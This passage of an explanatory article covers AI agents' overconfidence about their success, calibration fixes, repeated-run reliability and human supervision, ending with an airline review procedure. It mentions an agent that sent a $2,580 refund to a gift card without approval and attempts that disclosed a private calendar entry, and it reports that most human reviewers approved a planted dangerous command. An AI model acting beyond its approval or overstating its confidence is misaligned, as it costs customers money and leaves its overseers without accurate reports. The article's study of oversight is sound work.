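Faulty tests may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's audit reportedly found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. But even if tests wrongly rejected good work on 30 of these 100 tasks, the true success rate would be at most 65% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 52% for Gemini 3 Pro, so both would still be overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5's rate could reach 57%, close to its average estimate of 61%.

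For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterward. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the agent. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. Another agent estimated 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

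The overconfidence result is firm, but none of these differences in ranking is statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The three models also worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, and this last figure is below its true success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%. But the estimates fell by similar amounts whether the run later succeeded or failed, and Claude's fell slightly further in the successful runs. A harness that stopped runs when the estimate dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going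 to fail.

### Looking for bugs, and rescaling

Asking the models to look for bugs instead of confirmation lowered the estimates and improved calibration for every model. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups similar estimates together and averages the gaps between each group's average estimate and its success rate. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. Looking for bugs took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

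Looking for bugs sometimes turned up a real one. One task was to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier, and the attempted change failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs had followed the data further, seen that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and given it 25%.

But nearly all the estimates were too high, so simply lowering them can improve calibration. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug prompt lowered the estimates by 11 percentage points on successes and 12 on failures, so they distinguished successes from failures no better than before. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered the estimates more on failures than on successes, which would be a real improvement, but neither difference is significant.

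A uniform shift doesn't require a second agent. *Platt scaling* converts a stated estimate s into a new one,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

where a and b are two numbers fitted to past results. Applied to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates, this brought the ECE down to 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from the bug prompt. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that, for this model, the prompt had added no information that rescaling couldn't supply.

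Even with an ECE of 0.01, the engineer still can't tell which results are bad, because rescaling leaves the AUROC at 0.58. Rescaling does fix the overall decision. With estimates close to 35%, the engineer following the rule would review everything, which is correct at these prices.

Consulting several models doesn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, with an estimate of 50% as the dividing line. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

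### Learning from failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied how models use estimates of their own success. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the other two families showed no such trend.

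They then offered each model a series of nine work contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. It could see the outcomes of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious, so it turned down more of the tasks where its chances were poor, but it was no better at recognising which tasks it could do. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, even after half the contracts in a run had gone badly.

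The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were wrong. The engineer who relies on a stated 73% makes the same mistake, calculating correctly from a wrong number. This is encouraging for anyone supervising an agent, because correcting an estimate is easier than correcting a decision process.

On longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Barkan and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas in Kaddour's experiment Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The two experiments used different models, and Barkan's agents judged their own work in progress while Kaddour's judged a record of another agent's work. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

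Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success on terminal tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier benchmark and 15 on TerminalBench 2.1, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

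### Training for honest probabilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to state an honest probability, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model was sure of it or guessing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a method by Damani and colleagues that changes the reward to

R = y − (q − y)²

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*. If the true chance of success is p, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. For a model that succeeds 35% of the time, stating 73% costs 0.37 on average and stating 35% costs 0.23.

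Under this reward, a correct answer with a stated probability of zero earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with that stated probability. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) therefore tests two alternatives for agents that use tools. One reduces the penalty to a third of its weight, and the other ensures that any correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

An agent should estimate whether the whole job will succeed, though, because a run can fail even when an individual step is sensible. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-7B state a probability at every step and scored each one against the final outcome. In the text game AlfWorld, this lowered the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. On the first three steps, AUROC rose by between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on the exact reward.

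The model had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its predictions are still useful for deciding which requests should go straight to a person, but they don't help a reviewer choose between two attempts at the same request.

Hathidara also tried a much simpler predictor, based only on how many steps the agent had taken and how much text it had written. On recorded runs in three environments, this predictor had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 for the trained model's estimates. The step count partly reflects trouble that has already happened, so it is less useful early in a run. Even so, an airline should try the step count, or a word-counting program like the one that caught false successes, before paying to train a model.

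### The same task three times

Like GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, newer agents are reliable on some tasks and rarely succeed on others. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or reconciling bills, in workspaces full of messy and outdated files. They tested twelve models in five harnesses, for a total of 53,100 runs.

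GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 62.5% of single attempts. In three attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If the chance of success had been 62.5% on every task, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%. So the model was dependable on roughly half the tasks, failed all three attempts on a quarter, and had mixed results on the rest.

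Running a request three times and comparing the answers can therefore expose only some failures. In the worst case, where the attempts always give the same wrong answer when all three fail, about 66% of unanimous answers would be right (48.8 / 73.7), hardly better than a single attempt.

A base rate also depends on what counts as failure. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they had relied on, which most hosts would excuse. In a freight task, 40% of attempts made a more serious error by recommending a duplicate or incorrect payment. Of all attempts that met every requirement for correctness, 9.9% broke a safety requirement, for example by disclosing a private calendar entry.

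Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. A language model judged 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

### How people supervise agents

The usefulness of the review rule depends on how carefully the reviewer checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those actions are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention.

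In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so people may be more careful in real work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its classifier. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. If a result has an expected loss of $65, a reviewer who finds 13.6% of failures saves about $9, so a $40 review of that quality would cost more than it saves.

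People do object when an agent asks them about something worth considering, such as a plan, which gives them something to disagree with. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though some of those rejections are probably matters of taste.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that in another Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt more often, although The Decoder describes the difference as small. Experienced users seem to be replacing step-by-step approval with occasional intervention, which works as long as they notice when something goes wrong.

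Companies can also supervise an agent closely where it is new and relax supervision later. Google did this with Duplex, which phoned restaurants to make bookings, as Shivam recounts in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. Experienced operators supervised each new kind of call in real time until the system was good enough. In 2019, a person still had to step in on 15% of the calls Duplex began.

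### A procedure for the airline

An airline could put all this together as follows:

1. Have staff check a few hundred recent runs against the booking database, and count as failures only the mistakes that cost the airline or the traveller something.
2. Group the runs by the agent's stated probability, and replace each group's estimate with its actual success rate. (Platt scaling does the same job with a smooth curve.)
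3. Apply the review rule to each group.
4. Review a random sample of the groups that the rule says to skip.
5. Require approval before any action that the airline can't undo, whatever the estimate.

Suppose the airline checks 200 runs. An undetected failure costs $100, and a clerk's review costs $15 and finds every failure.

| Stated probability | Runs | Successes | Actual rate | Expected loss without review | Decision |
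|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 120 | 108 | 90% | $10 | Skip |
| 70% to 89% | 60 | 36 | 60% | $40 | Review |
| Below 70% | 20 | 6 | 30% | $70 | Review |

When the agent states an 88% chance of success, the implied expected loss is $12. Without rescaling, the clerk would therefore skip that result, although results like it are wrong 40% of the time. Reviewing the lower two groups costs $1,200, and the 12 failures in the top group cost another $1,200, for a total of $2,400. Reviewing everything would cost $3,000, and reviewing nothing would cost $5,000. The saving depends on the groups having different success rates. If the estimates were as uninformative as GPT-5.2-Codex's, all three rates would be about the same, and the airline would have to review everything or nothing.

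The decision to skip the top group is the least certain. With 120 runs, the group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, so the expected loss from skipping a review is between $6 and $17, while a review costs $15. If clerks read only the doubtful results, the airline will never learn whether skipping the top group is the right choice. Reading one in ten of the top group costs $180 and should catch about one failure, which saves roughly $120, so the information costs the airline about $60. The airline needs to collect many of these reviews before drawing conclusions, because even 50 in a row without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. If the model changes, the airline has to start counting again.

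The harness should hold the last step until a person approves it, because a later review can't recover money that has gone to the wrong place. The $2,580 refund that an agent sent to a gift card without asking should have waited for approval. Approval requests should be few, and each should show the clerk the amount, the destination and what the customer asked for. A clerk who also has to approve every database lookup may stop reading the requests carefully and miss one that matters.
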